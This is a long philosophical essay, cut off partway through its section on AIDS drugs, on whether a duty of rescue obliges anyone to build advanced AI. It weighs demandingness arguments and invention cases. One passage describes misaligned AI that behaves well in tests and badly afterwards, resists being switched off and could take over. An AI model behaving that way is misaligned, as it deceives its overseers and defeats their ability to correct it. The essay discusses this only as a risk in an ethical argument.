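# Does a duty of rescue oblige anyone to build advanced AI?

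## The argument from rescue to building AI

According to the argument from rescue, the ordinary duty to save people from death can oblige someone to build advanced artificial intelligence. Disease, ageing and war kill people every day. An AI system as good as the best human scientists, or far better, might find cures that people would otherwise find decades later or never. Anyone who could build it without unacceptable sacrifice but chose not to would then do wrong, like a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning and walks on. But the system might also kill people, many of whom never agreed to that risk, whereas a passer-by who wades into a pond does not usually endanger anyone else. The greatest hopes and fears both concern superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task.

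### Rescue, beneficence, and two kinds of duty

A duty of rescue is a duty to save a person in serious danger when one can do so at an acceptable sacrifice. The political philosopher David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* (2019), holds that the endangered person has a right to be rescued. A strong swimmer who watches a bather drown therefore wrongs the bather, and a bystander who cannot swim may use reasonable force to get the swimmer into the water. Miller does not try to specify the greatest sacrifice a rescuer must make, saying only that it must be significantly less than the harm to the victim.

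The duty of beneficence is a wider, general duty to benefit others, and it usually leaves a choice of whom to help, when and how. In *Distributive Justice and Beneficence*, the bioethicists David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum explain how this general duty becomes a duty of rescue. A person's claim to help gets stronger the more good the help would do, and weaker the more the helper would have to sacrifice. While the claim is too weak to override the helper's freedom to pursue her own projects, she may choose which needs to meet over her lifetime, provided that she contributes substantially for someone of her means. Once the claim is strong enough, she must help this person now, so years of gifts to a malaria charity would not excuse her for leaving a child to drown in a pond.

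A duty of beneficence could hardly single out AI, since a programmer could satisfy it by giving money away or retraining as a nurse. The argument therefore depends on the stricter duty of rescue, which has been used this way before. In *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, Chan and Harris (2008) argued that the duty of rescue obliges people to support and take part in scientific research that may save lives. The philosopher Iain Brassington had objected that research is only one form of rescue, and that food or health care might come first. Chan and Harris replied that competing duties have to be ranked, but the lower ones still hold. A research volunteer who passes a drowning child on the way to an appointment should save the child, then go back to the laboratory the next day. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a response to an earlier paper by Harris, accepts that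 research is an important social good but places taking part among the duties that leave people a choice. Someone who declines to work on AI could likewise argue that any duty to do so leaves them a choice.

Distance raises a further problem. For Miller, the duty arises from a direct encounter, because the person close at hand is usually the only one who can act in time and has come face to face with someone in desperate need. He allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who sees a stranger in peril through a remote camera and controls the only drone in the area. DeGrazia and Millum think that distance has no moral relevance and that the duty depends on how badly someone needs help and whether the agent can give it. An AI developer will never meet most of the people whom a new cure might save, and some of them are not yet ill. On Miller's account, the developer looks more like a donor to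 a distant charity than a swimmer on the beach, so the argument from rescue fits DeGrazia and Millum's view much better.

Duties to help people are positive duties, and duties not to harm them are negative duties. Lichtenberg points out in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes negative duties, whereas the existence of positive duties to give aid is controversial. The philosopher Bernard Gert, for example, recognised duties to help only where a person's role creates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports that most moral philosophers accept both kinds of duty and keep them distinct. Chan and Harris distinguish them less sharply, because they regard failing to prevent harm as no less reprehensible than doing it. If they are right, refusing to build a life-saving AI could be as grave as killing.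 The people AI killed would also count for exactly as much as the people it saved, and the question would come down to numbers and probabilities. Anyone who thinks the negative duty is stricter will require AI to save far more people than it kills.

### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will die of non-AI causes, that is, of dangers that exist whether or not anyone builds advanced AI.
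2. Advanced AI would save many of them.
3. No safer means would save them.
4. Some agent can build advanced AI at acceptable cost.
5. The danger to other people does not make building it wrong.
6. So that agent must build it.

The first four steps follow a standard account of when people must help, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence. On that account, a person must help when someone else risks a significant loss, the helper's action is necessary to prevent it and likely to succeed, helping brings the helper no significant risk or burden, and the gain outweighs any burden there is. Step 5 has no counterpart in these conditions, which weigh the helper's interests against those of the person helped and leave out third parties, the bystanders who were not in the original danger but whom a rescue endangers. Chan and Harris leave them out too. The omission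 doesn't matter in the shallow pond example, where the rescue endangers no bystanders. But building advanced AI would be a risky rescue, one that endangers third parties, and on an enormous scale.

For disease and ageing, step 1 is beyond dispute. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts the toll of disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 deaths a day. Step 1 is less certain for pandemics and nuclear war, because those deaths may never happen. Step 2 is a forecast in both cases. The proposals to build superintelligence against disease and ageing, or against threats to human survival, test how far anyone can rely on that forecast.

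Step 3 is the necessity condition, which can be read strictly or loosely. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish what is necessary for an outcome from what is the best feasible way to reach it. If a means is necessary, the outcome is impossible without it. The best feasible means may have alternatives in theory, but present resources and institutions put them out of reach. Read strictly, step 3 is very hard to establish, since medical researchers cured many diseases before they had AI. Read loosely, it depends on why the alternatives are out of reach. A company that could pay for a slower and safer method cannot call that method infeasible just because it prefers not to pay. Some opponents of superintelligence reject the step outright. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with its call for a prohibition, Johnnie Moore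 wanted powerful AI tools to help cure diseases but called smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary". AI-designed drugs are the obvious test of that view. The atomic bomb raises a different problem for step 3, because a project can stop being necessary before it succeeds.

The drowning child example and Peter Singer's principle about how much a rescuer must sacrifice belong to step 4. The examples of forceps, seat belts and AIDS drugs are relevant to the move from step 4 to step 6. Someone who already has a life-saving invention may have a duty to share it, but that does not imply that anyone had a duty to invent it.

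Three cases test step 5. In the rescue jeep and runaway trolley thought experiments, someone saves some people by killing another person, who gains nothing. Mass vaccination endangers people who also stand to benefit from it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence raises the question of consent, because it would make building superintelligence conditional on public agreement.

Developers train advanced AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour, and they cannot yet reliably check what a trained system is aiming at. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If it could also out-plan and out-hack the people in charge of it, it could stop them from switching it off, take over things they need to live, or release a weapon against them. People could also deliberately use an obedient system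 to do similar damage. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports this estimate but does not share Hubinger's fear, and worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. All such estimates are personal judgements that cannot be based on past cases. Still, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone alive means roughly 800 million expected deaths, and extinction would also kill the patients the builders had hoped to save.

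### Permitted, required, and wrong to refuse

An act is required if it is wrong not to do it, and forbidden if it is wrong to do it. If neither is wrong, the act is merely permitted. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that this scheme has no proper place for the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. His act is morally far better than an indifferent one, but nobody could have demanded it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, or good but optional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the long dispute over where they begin. Building advanced AI fits this category poorly because AI developers risk other people's lives, while Urmson's soldier gives up his own.

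Defenders of AI development often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that building it is permitted, that building it is required, and that not building it is wrong even when others object. Whatever is required is also permitted, so proving a duty to build AI would also prove that building it is permitted. But an act can be permitted without being required. A healthy adult, for example, may give a kidney to a stranger but does no wrong by keeping it. Steps 1 to 5 could therefore all be true and a developer could still be free to do something else, unless some principle turns the permission into a duty. The philosopher Helen Frowe has proposed one such principle, the Requirement Thesis, for cases in which harming someone prevents a much greater harm to others.

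Even a duty to build advanced AI might lapse if the people in danger refused to accept the risk. Anyone who thinks that not building it would still be wrong needs a separate argument that the duty survives their refusal. The investor Marc Andreessen took a position at least this strong in his techno-optimist manifesto. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder". On that view, voters who support a ban are as culpable as engineers who decline to build AI.

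Whether there is a duty to build advanced AI affects whether someone who quits the work owes an explanation. Franzen recounts that the AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If there is no such duty, Coxon did no wrong by leaving, and he need not show that the technology would have failed to cure anyone. His former colleagues still have to justify the danger to which they expose other people. If there is a duty, Coxon owes an explanation too, perhaps that the danger made the work wrong or that the duty was never his.

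### Who would have the duty

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The "can" in step 4 means different things for a researcher, a company, a state and humanity as a whole. But for any of them to have the duty, they must be able to save people by building AI, not just be able to build it.

A researcher cannot build a frontier system alone, but she can join or leave a laboratory. Miller argues that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty falls on the group until a fair procedure divides it among them. He imagines Alice, who tries to organise the bystanders on a beach to rescue a bather, but the others will not cooperate. In Miller's view, she has a strong moral reason to save the bather, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but no duty of justice to do it alone. A researcher who has not been fairly assigned the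 work seems to be in much the same position. Lifeguards and firefighters have a more demanding duty because they chose a role that brings it, as an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine explains. An AI researcher has a contract with an employer, but she would take on a duty like theirs only by making some further promise.

A large AI company has the money, computers and staff to build advanced AI. It may not be able to do so safely while its rivals push ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier development. It is also unclear whether the duty falls on companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that the obligation to uphold human rights was at first thought to fall mainly on states, and they treat the responsibility of technologists as an open question.

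A state can raise taxes, fund laboratories and pass laws. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, note that institutions can spread the burden of a rescue over many people, as taxpayers do when they fund a fire brigade. They add that an institution is responsible first to its own members, and must be fair to all of them when deciding how much to spend on saving a few. An AI project complicates this because one state's citizens might receive most of the cures while the whole world bears the risk. A state can also protect life by restricting AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a work on international law, argues that states must regulate AI even though scientists disagree about the threat.

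Humanity as a whole has the most resources but is the least able to decide how to use them. Some rescues are beyond any one person, such as that of the young footballers trapped in a flooded cave in Thailand. The Philosophers' Magazine essay assigns these to a "corporate" duty that falls on some social body. It is less clear whether an unorganised crowd can have such a duty. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that it cannot until it has a procedure for making decisions, though its members have a duty to form one. Miller replies that a duty to organise makes little sense unless the group already had a duty to rescue. On either view, humanity would first have to set up some way of deciding together whether to build advanced AI.

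## A drowning child: how much one person must give up

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) asked what people in rich countries owed them. He used the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man can wade in and pull the child out, though his clothes will get muddy, and hardly anyone doubts that he ought to.

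Singer explained this judgement with a principle that comes in a strong and a moderate version. On the strong version, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". On the moderate version, they ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both versions require the man to get muddy, but they differ when a rescue requires a greater sacrifice. If he could save the child only by losing a hand, the moderate version would let him walk on, because a hand is morally significant, but the strong version would still require the rescue, because a hand matters less than a life. Singer thought the strong version was correct. He offered the moderate one to show that even a principle few people could reject would transform the way the rich live.

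In Singer's principle, "sacrificing" covers the rescuer's own losses, but also causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, and failing to promote a comparable good. The principle therefore doesn't require a man to save the child if he would have to drown another swimmer to do it. But there is no other swimmer in the pond, so the example tests only how much the rescuer himself must give up, which is step 4 of the argument for building AI.

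### Distance and other rescuers

Neither version mentions how far away the victim is, and Singer thought that was right. If morality is impartial, we cannot count a person for less because she lives ten thousand miles away. He allowed one practical reason for helping neighbours first, since people may be better able to judge what a neighbour needs and to provide it. But he argued that by 1971, fast transport and relief organisations with expert observers on the spot had largely removed that reason.

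Singer argues that physical distance does not weaken the duty to help. Miller, who ties the duty to a direct encounter, would disagree. But even on Singer's terms, AI raises a practical problem, because it is uncertain whether the help will work. Relief workers in Bengal could see who was hungry and check whether food reached them, but nobody can do the same for patients whom an unbuilt system might cure.

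The presence of other possible rescuers does not reduce the duty either. If several people stand around the pond and do nothing, the child's need is as great as before, and so is each onlooker's duty. Singer then considered a more careful argument for a limit on what each person must give. On this argument, if everyone in a comfortable position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and no one has reason to give more than others in the same position, so no one has to give more than £5. Singer replied that the first premise is about what would happen if everyone gave, while the conclusion is about what people must do now, when most give nothing and an extra pound still feeds somebody.

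If everybody reasoned that way and gave nearly all they had, the relief fund would end up with far more than it could use, which seems absurd. But that could happen only if all the donors gave at once without expecting the others to, because someone who knows that others have given, or will, has less left to do. So for Singer, how much a person must give depends greatly on what other rescuers can be expected to do, and not on their mere existence. If a laboratory would easily find someone else just as good, an engineer who turns it down leaves the patients only slightly worse off.

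Because neither distance nor the number of other people who could help limits the duty, the strong version requires people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them or their dependants as much as it helped the recipient. Singer accepted that this would reduce a donor to nearly the circumstances of a Bengali refugee. He also accepted that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allowed that exhausted people help less. In a later postscript he added that his argument was never only about food and that aid should take whatever form works best. He thought agricultural development was usually a better long-term investment than famine relief. Medical research could qualify on the same grounds, but the history of forceps, seat belts and AIDS drugs raises the further question of whether anyone must invent a means of rescue that does not yet exist.

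### The demandingness objection

Many philosophers conclude that a principle with these consequences must be false because it requires people to give up too much. This is called the demandingness objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes attempts to weaken the duty to promote the good from attempts to keep it but add a permission to do less. The objection takes several forms, which protect different things.

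In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Bernard Williams attacked utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, partly for how it treats a person's own projects. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* sets out his example of George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will go on without him, and in Williams's example the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. A utilitarian should tell George to take the job. Williams thought that this treats the convictions George has built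 his life around as one more preference, to be dropped whenever dropping it would produce more well-being overall. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) record his further complaint that utilitarianism makes people answerable for what others do.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler turned part of this thought into a rule that lets each person give her own interests extra weight. If she may count her own losses M times over, she may refuse to help whenever M times her loss is at least as great as the overall loss her refusal would cause. If M is 100, she need not lose a leg to save a stranger from a week of illness, but she must ruin her clothes to save a child. Neither Scheffler nor anyone else has given a figure for M, so the rule doesn't settle how much a person must give up.

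In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued on grounds of fairness among rescuers that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. This resembles the £5 argument but is more careful. Drowning cases still pose a problem for it. If two children are drowning and one of two adults walks away, Murphy's principle implies that the other adult has done his share once he has pulled out one child, and may leave the second to drown. Murphy attributed our horror at such a man to what his refusal reveals about his character. Most people would say that he also does something wrong.

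Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), studied what happens when small sacrifices repeat. If a rescuer asks each time whether one more sacrifice is small beside a life, the answer will be yes until she has almost nothing left. She could instead ask about the total she has given so far. Cullity defended a limit by looking at what people are saved for. Part of the reason to save a life is that the person can go on to have friendships, a family and pursuits of her own. It would be odd if we were required to secure these goods for others but it was wrong for anyone to have them. So people may keep the goods that make a life worth saving, though not every luxury that comes with them. Cullity's limit seems the most convincing of the four, because it does not depend on an unknown multiplier or on what other rescuers do. Most well-off people would still have to give a good deal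 under it.

### Replies to the objection

Singer thought that if his principle is sound, the ordinary moral standards that conflict with it are mistaken. He also considered a worry he found in Henry Sidgwick and Urmson, that a very strict moral code might lead people to give up on morality altogether. He answered that this would be a reason to be careful about what we demand of other people, but would not change what each of us ought to do.

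In "Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?" (1984), Shelly Kagan challenged defenders of a limit to justify it, and argued that Scheffler's permission allows too much. If I may keep $10,000 instead of spending it to save a stranger, because my own losses count for more, then by the same rule I may kill an uncle to inherit $10,000. Defenders of the permission therefore need a separate rule against doing harm. A permission to protect one's own life and plans may excuse an engineer from joining a rescue, but not a developer who endangers other people because a safer design would cost him money.

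Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, argued that our leniency towards people who do not give to charity is a kind of illusion. In one of his cases, a driver finds an injured man who will lose a leg unless he gets to hospital, but whose blood will ruin the car's leather seats, which would cost over $5,000. People condemn a driver who leaves him. In another, someone throws away a UNICEF appeal, although $100 would prevent more than thirty children's deaths, and people hardly object. Unger examined the differences between such cases, including distance, urgency and the presence of other possible rescuers, and found none that could justify judging them so differently. He concluded that a typical well-off person must give away most of her assets and much of her income.

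Unger assumed that $3 would save a child, though he suspected that figure was too low. The charity evaluator GiveWell now estimates that saving a life through the best charities costs several thousand dollars. The higher cost does not refute Unger, because helping the injured man in his example also costs thousands. But it makes saving a life by donating a larger sacrifice than muddying one's clothes, so it matters a good deal whether the duty of rescue covers only cheap rescues.

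Many bioethicists follow Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in holding that people must help only when doing so brings no very significant risk, cost or burden. Rulli and Millum doubt this. They use a case from Unger in which a man can save a child on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and many people think he must. They also cite Darrell Krushelnicki, a driver who in 2012 used his Hummer to shield four children from an oncoming car. Medicine already has a duty of this sort, since a psychiatrist must warn the people whom a dangerous patient threatens, even though breaking confidentiality can expose a doctor to civil or criminal liability.

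The duty can therefore require more than a trivial sacrifice. But the sports car is a single loss that leaves its owner's family and job unaffected. Rulli and Millum don't claim that the case settles how much a person must do when people keep needing rescue. They describe malaria researchers in Mali who find that a woman in their study has a heart defect that no hospital in the country can treat. Flying her abroad for surgery might save her. They suggest that a researcher of ordinary means who personally paid for this would deserve praise but may have no duty to do it.

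### Free to refuse, but not to save fewer

Suppose a building is about to fall on two children. A passer-by can do nothing, hold up a beam in a way that saves one of them, or hold it up slightly differently and save both. Either rescue will crush her arms. Most people think she may do nothing, since losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. They also think it would be wrong to save only one child when she could save both with the same injury. The philosopher Joe Horton pointed out that this is strange, because if saving nobody is permissible and saving one is wrong, it can seem that a person unwilling to save both ought to save nobody.

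Theron Pummer's solution, in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), is that the loss of her arms can justify staying out of the building, but once she has accepted that loss, it gives her no reason to save one child rather than two. So a person is allowed to decline to help when helping requires a great sacrifice, but if she does help, she might have to choose the option that saves more. Saving nobody would still not be better than saving one, since saving one leaves a child alive. Pummer has also applied this kind of reasoning to Frowe's Requirement Thesis, a dispute that belongs in the discussion of the runaway trolley.

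The rule assumes that it matters how many people are saved, which some philosophers deny. Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, imagines three strangers drowning on one side and one on the other, with a single lifebuoy to throw. A sceptic asks who is wronged if the one gets it, since none of the three had a stronger claim than he did. Pummer answers that each of the three could complain that the rescuer was willing to let three people die to save him, but not to let one die to save her. He grants that people may favour a friend over several strangers. He doubts that this justifies choosing the less effective charity when a donor knows only that one saves three times as many people as another, because she then has no connection to anyone they would save.

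Most career choices are impersonal in this way, so the rule applies widely. Consider a doctor who is willing to give five years to work abroad and can choose between two postings that are equally hard on her. She may stay at home, but if she goes, and one posting would save twice as many patients, she needs a better reason than a prettier coastline to take the other. In practice, two postings are rarely equally hard on a person. One may suit her abilities or be nearer her parents, and Pummer's theory allows for personal sacrifice and autonomy. He nevertheless concludes that many people must give at least as much help over their lives as they would have given as effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. The review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Pummer's explanations have limited value for readers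 who do not share his intuitions. The objection is fair when it comes to careers, because almost everyone agrees about the two children under the building, but many people would not apply the same verdict to a choice of job.

### Ten years of an engineer's life

Suppose a medical laboratory asks a thirty-five-year-old railway engineer, who is very good at software, to spend the next ten years building AI to find new treatments. She would earn less, move away from her friends and give up the railway work she loves. The AI work would endanger no one. Her joining would save 200 people if nobody else could do the work, but only two extra people if the laboratory's next candidate were nearly as good. These figures are invented, and a real engineer could not know them.

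We can compare the offer with two pond cases. In the first, she rescues one drowning child and loses a morning and a suit. In the second, she finds a different child in the pond on each of 230 working mornings a year, and each rescue takes an hour. Over ten years she would save 2,300 children in 2,300 hours. Work at the laboratory would take about 20,000 hours, or 100 hours for each of the 200 people.

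| View | One child | A child every working morning | Ten years on medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, strong version | Must save | Must save them all | Must accept, unless she could do more good elsewhere |
| Singer, moderate version | Must save | Must continue at least until the losses become morally significant | May refuse |
| Scheffler | Must save | Must save them all, on any modest multiplier | Depends on the multiplier and on who would replace her |
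| Murphy | Must save | Must do her share of the mornings | May refuse if it exceeds her fair share |
| Cullity | Must save | Must continue until the total costs her the central goods of a life | May refuse if it would cost her those goods |
| Pummer | Must save | Must do a great deal, with a limit set by cost and autonomy | May refuse, but may not choose a less effective rescue at the same cost |

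The views agree about the single child, so that case helps us very little in thinking about careers. The daily ponds are harder, but she can still stop, and every child she has already pulled out stays alive. If she leaves the laboratory after two years, however, she may have saved nobody, so she has to weigh the whole decade at once rather than as a series of sacrifices, each too small to refuse.

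Under Scheffler's rule, whether she may refuse depends heavily on who would replace her. Suppose losing the ten years is a tenth as bad for her as dying. If nobody else could do the work, refusing causes an overall loss equal to 199.9 deaths, and she would have to count her own loss 1,999 times over to be free to refuse. If the next candidate is nearly as good, that figure falls to 19. The permission to favour one's own life might therefore let an ordinary recruit refuse, but not the only person who could do the job.

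Murphy would ask what the engineer would lose if everyone did their part. Taxpayers and donors would then presumably pay her well and other engineers would share the work, so her loss would be small. On his view, she need not make up for people who don't do their part. For Williams, much would depend on whether railways are at the centre of her life. If she had worked on betting software that bored her, he would have little to say in her defence.

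Under Pummer's rule, if she is willing to give up the decade, and a vaccine programme that would require the same sacrifice could save 300 people, she ought to choose the vaccines. Recruiters for AI projects tend to leave this out. She could also keep her job and give away $20,000 a year. At $5,000 a life, that would save 40 people over the ten years with a much smaller sacrifice. She may do this instead of joining the laboratory if the extra sacrifice of joining is large enough. On Singer's strong version, she may not do this if the laboratory really would save 200 people.

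Many actual recruits to AI companies have a weaker case for refusing than the railway engineer, because the new job pays better than the old one and they want it anyway. Demandingness gives them almost no reason to refuse, but they may still object that they would be helping to build something dangerous.

### Responsibility for a disaster as a cost

Now suppose the medical system could also design pathogens, and someone might steal it. The engineer says she could not bear to share responsibility if it killed people. This sounds like a personal sacrifice, so perhaps it belongs in step 4 with the lost friends and the smaller salary.

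Some of it does. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a spectator does not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. An engineer whose careful work ended in an epidemic might feel the same regret for the rest of her life, and might also face lawsuits and public hatred. Any view that counts a rescuer's losses should count these, multiplied by the chance that they happen. But surgeons and ambulance drivers also risk such regret, and we do not usually think that the risk excuses them from treating people.

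The deaths themselves are losses to the people who die, not to the engineer. If the danger makes the work wrong, she must refuse even if she would feel no guilt about doing it. If it doesn't, treating the same deaths as a burden on her conscience counts them twice. On Singer's wide use of "sacrifice", doing wrong or causing a comparable harm does block the duty to help, but this exception doesn't cover the rescuer's comfort. The danger to others belongs in step 5. Treating it as a personal loss would also have the strange result that a callous engineer, who would lose nothing by it, has a stronger duty to join than a conscientious one.

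George's older colleague would tell her that somebody else will build the system if she doesn't. If that is true, she contributes less to any disaster, but also less to the cures. A recruiter cannot claim both that 200 people will die without her and that the danger will be there whether or not she joins. The argument works better if she is more careful than her replacement and would make the project safer. Then she might have a reason to join a project that she wishes did not exist. George has a similar reason, since the next candidate would pursue the research with more zeal, but Williams still thought the utilitarian advice to take the job was wrong.

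### Companies and states

The most persuasive limits on the duty all concern individuals, who each have one life to lead. Companies and states have no friendships to lose or childhood ambitions to abandon. The people who bear the cost of their spending can object on their own behalf, but a large institution can divide the burden until each person's objection is slight. Keeping the Bengali refugees alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, which no private donor could have paid without ruin. That was a little over £8 for each person in Britain. Singer noted that Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million.

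States do reach a limit eventually. Singer observed that a country giving away 40% of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had given 25%. A medical AI programme would cost far less than that. Rulli and Millum draw a more serious limit from fairness to the other people with a claim on an institution's money. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Despite public outrage, the legislature later chose to extend basic care to many people rather than pay for expensive procedures for a few. Rulli and Millum think that such a refusal might have been justified. A health ministry could similarly turn down an AI project by showing that clinics or vaccines would do more for its citizens, but it could not object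 that the project would leave it no time for its own interests.

Companies vary more in how much they would have to give up. If taking on a rescue would bankrupt a start-up with twelve employees, its owner may lose her savings and her life's work, and her complaint is much like the engineer's. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the same project might cost each shareholder a small part of a dividend. Its directors may have legal duties to those shareholders, but those duties concern whose money it is, and the shareholders could still decide to spend it.

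A rich institution could also greatly reduce what the engineer has to give up. It could match her railway salary, divide the ten years into two-year postings shared among five people, and keep her old job open. On most of the views above, the less she has to give up, the weaker her reason for refusing. But these arrangements would not make the system less dangerous to people outside the laboratory.

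## Forceps, seat belts and AIDS drugs: sharing an invention and having to make one

The man at the pond can save the child by wading in, but an AI laboratory would first have to invent its means of rescue. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin their paper with two historical cases of people who had just invented something that saved lives and had to decide whether to share it.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and used them successfully in difficult births. Other doctors could attempt a caesarean section, which was often fatal, or try to break the mother's pubic bone. The Chamberlens kept the forceps secret for more than three generations because secrecy was good for business. They hid the instrument in their bags and worked under drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented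 independently, and within a decade forceps were part of ordinary medical practice. Ninety years after Palfijn's demonstration, a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house in Essex noticed a trapdoor and found three pairs of the original forceps under the floor.

In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its patented three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed the belt after noticing that simpler ones let people fall forward in a crash, injuring their heads, spines and internal organs. His design halved the rate of injury and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

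Hardly anyone would defend the Chamberlens' secrecy. But if they had been drapers with no interest in childbirth, even more mothers would have died, and nobody would blame the family. It seems odd to condemn people who saved some women when we would excuse them for saving none. The case of the two children under the collapsing building raised the same puzzle, and a similar answer works here. Learning surgery and inventing an instrument may be too much to ask of a draper, but once the Chamberlens had the forceps, sharing them would have cost only some income. So we can condemn the secrecy without supposing anyone had a duty to invent forceps.

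### What the beneficence argument supports

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh defend what they call the Central Claim, that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. One of their five arguments, from beneficence, starts with act consequentialism, the theory that each person must do whatever leads to the best overall outcome. Many philosophers reject that theory as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh fall back on the weaker principle that people who could do an enormous amount of good at "little or minor cost" to themselves should do it. They argue that the developers of an advanced technology can often do that much good by spreading its benefits widely, often with little sacrifice, and that it would be wrong not to in those cases.

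The argument applies only to technologies that are transformational and beneficial. A technology is "beneficial" in this sense if we can expect it to create enormous value when people distribute and use it well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the Central Claim might not apply to advanced AI if it did not meet this standard. They therefore assume much of what the argument from rescue has to prove in step 2, that advanced AI would save many people.

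Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider the objection that building something like advanced AI takes vast resources and years of effort, which is not a minor sacrifice. They reply that we should judge a sacrifice against the gain it makes possible, and that even a very large one is minor beside the benefits of a world-changing technology. The philosopher Richard Miller disagrees, holding that we should judge a principle by how much it requires a person to give up in absolute terms, however much others gain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that morality can require substantial sacrifices anyway, and that good institutions could spread the benefits while still giving inventors a return.

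The reply is convincing about sharing but much less so about inventing. Imagine a company that has spent $10 billion on a system that designs vaccines, and could give poor countries the use of it for another $50 million. The $10 billion is spent whether or not the company shares, so it need only compare $50 million with the lives that sharing would save. Before it started, it had to consider the whole $10.05 billion and the possibility that the system would never work. If the chance of success was one in twenty, the expected gain was a twentieth of the gain from a working system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh overlook this difference when they compare the cost of creating a technology with the gains from distributing it. And if only the ratio of cost to gain mattered, the duty on inventors would again amount to Singer's strong principle and face the demandingness objection.

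So the argument supports a claim on technologies that exist or that somebody is already developing. A laboratory that is building medical AI should design it for malaria patients in Malawi as well as cancer patients in Boston. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the phrase "benefit from their invention" to mean a share of the resulting goods, services or money, rather than a claim that someone must do the inventing. They come closest to a duty to create when they cite the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which calls for steps towards the "development and the diffusion of science". A government could take such steps without building any particular machine.

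A duty to create advanced AI would need further premises. People would need a claim to remedies that do not yet exist, as well as to existing ones. The inventor would need good reason to expect success, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves point out that nobody can tell in advance which lines of research will succeed. Penicillin, for example, was discovered by chance. The burden of the whole attempt, including its failures, would have to be acceptable. We would also have to explain why the duty falls on this inventor when others could try, and why the money should not go to clinics. Building the AI would also have to be permissible despite the danger to other people, a question that hardly arises with a seat belt.

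These premises are sometimes true. Suppose Bohlin had pictured the complete design one morning while shaving, felt almost certain that it would work, and never bothered to draw it. He would surely have done wrong, even though he had no belt to share. The difference between a duty to share and a duty to invent therefore depends on how much the work demands, how likely it is to succeed and who else could do it. Building advanced AI is very different from drawing that belt in all three respects.

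### AIDS drugs and the companies that make them

Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from multiplying and can keep an infected person alive for decades, but at first few people in poor countries could afford them. Kapstein and Busby (2011) trace how this changed, up to the United Nations' declaration that everyone who needed the drugs should have them. This was the first time the international community had pledged long-term care for the sick, in this case about 30 million people living with HIV.

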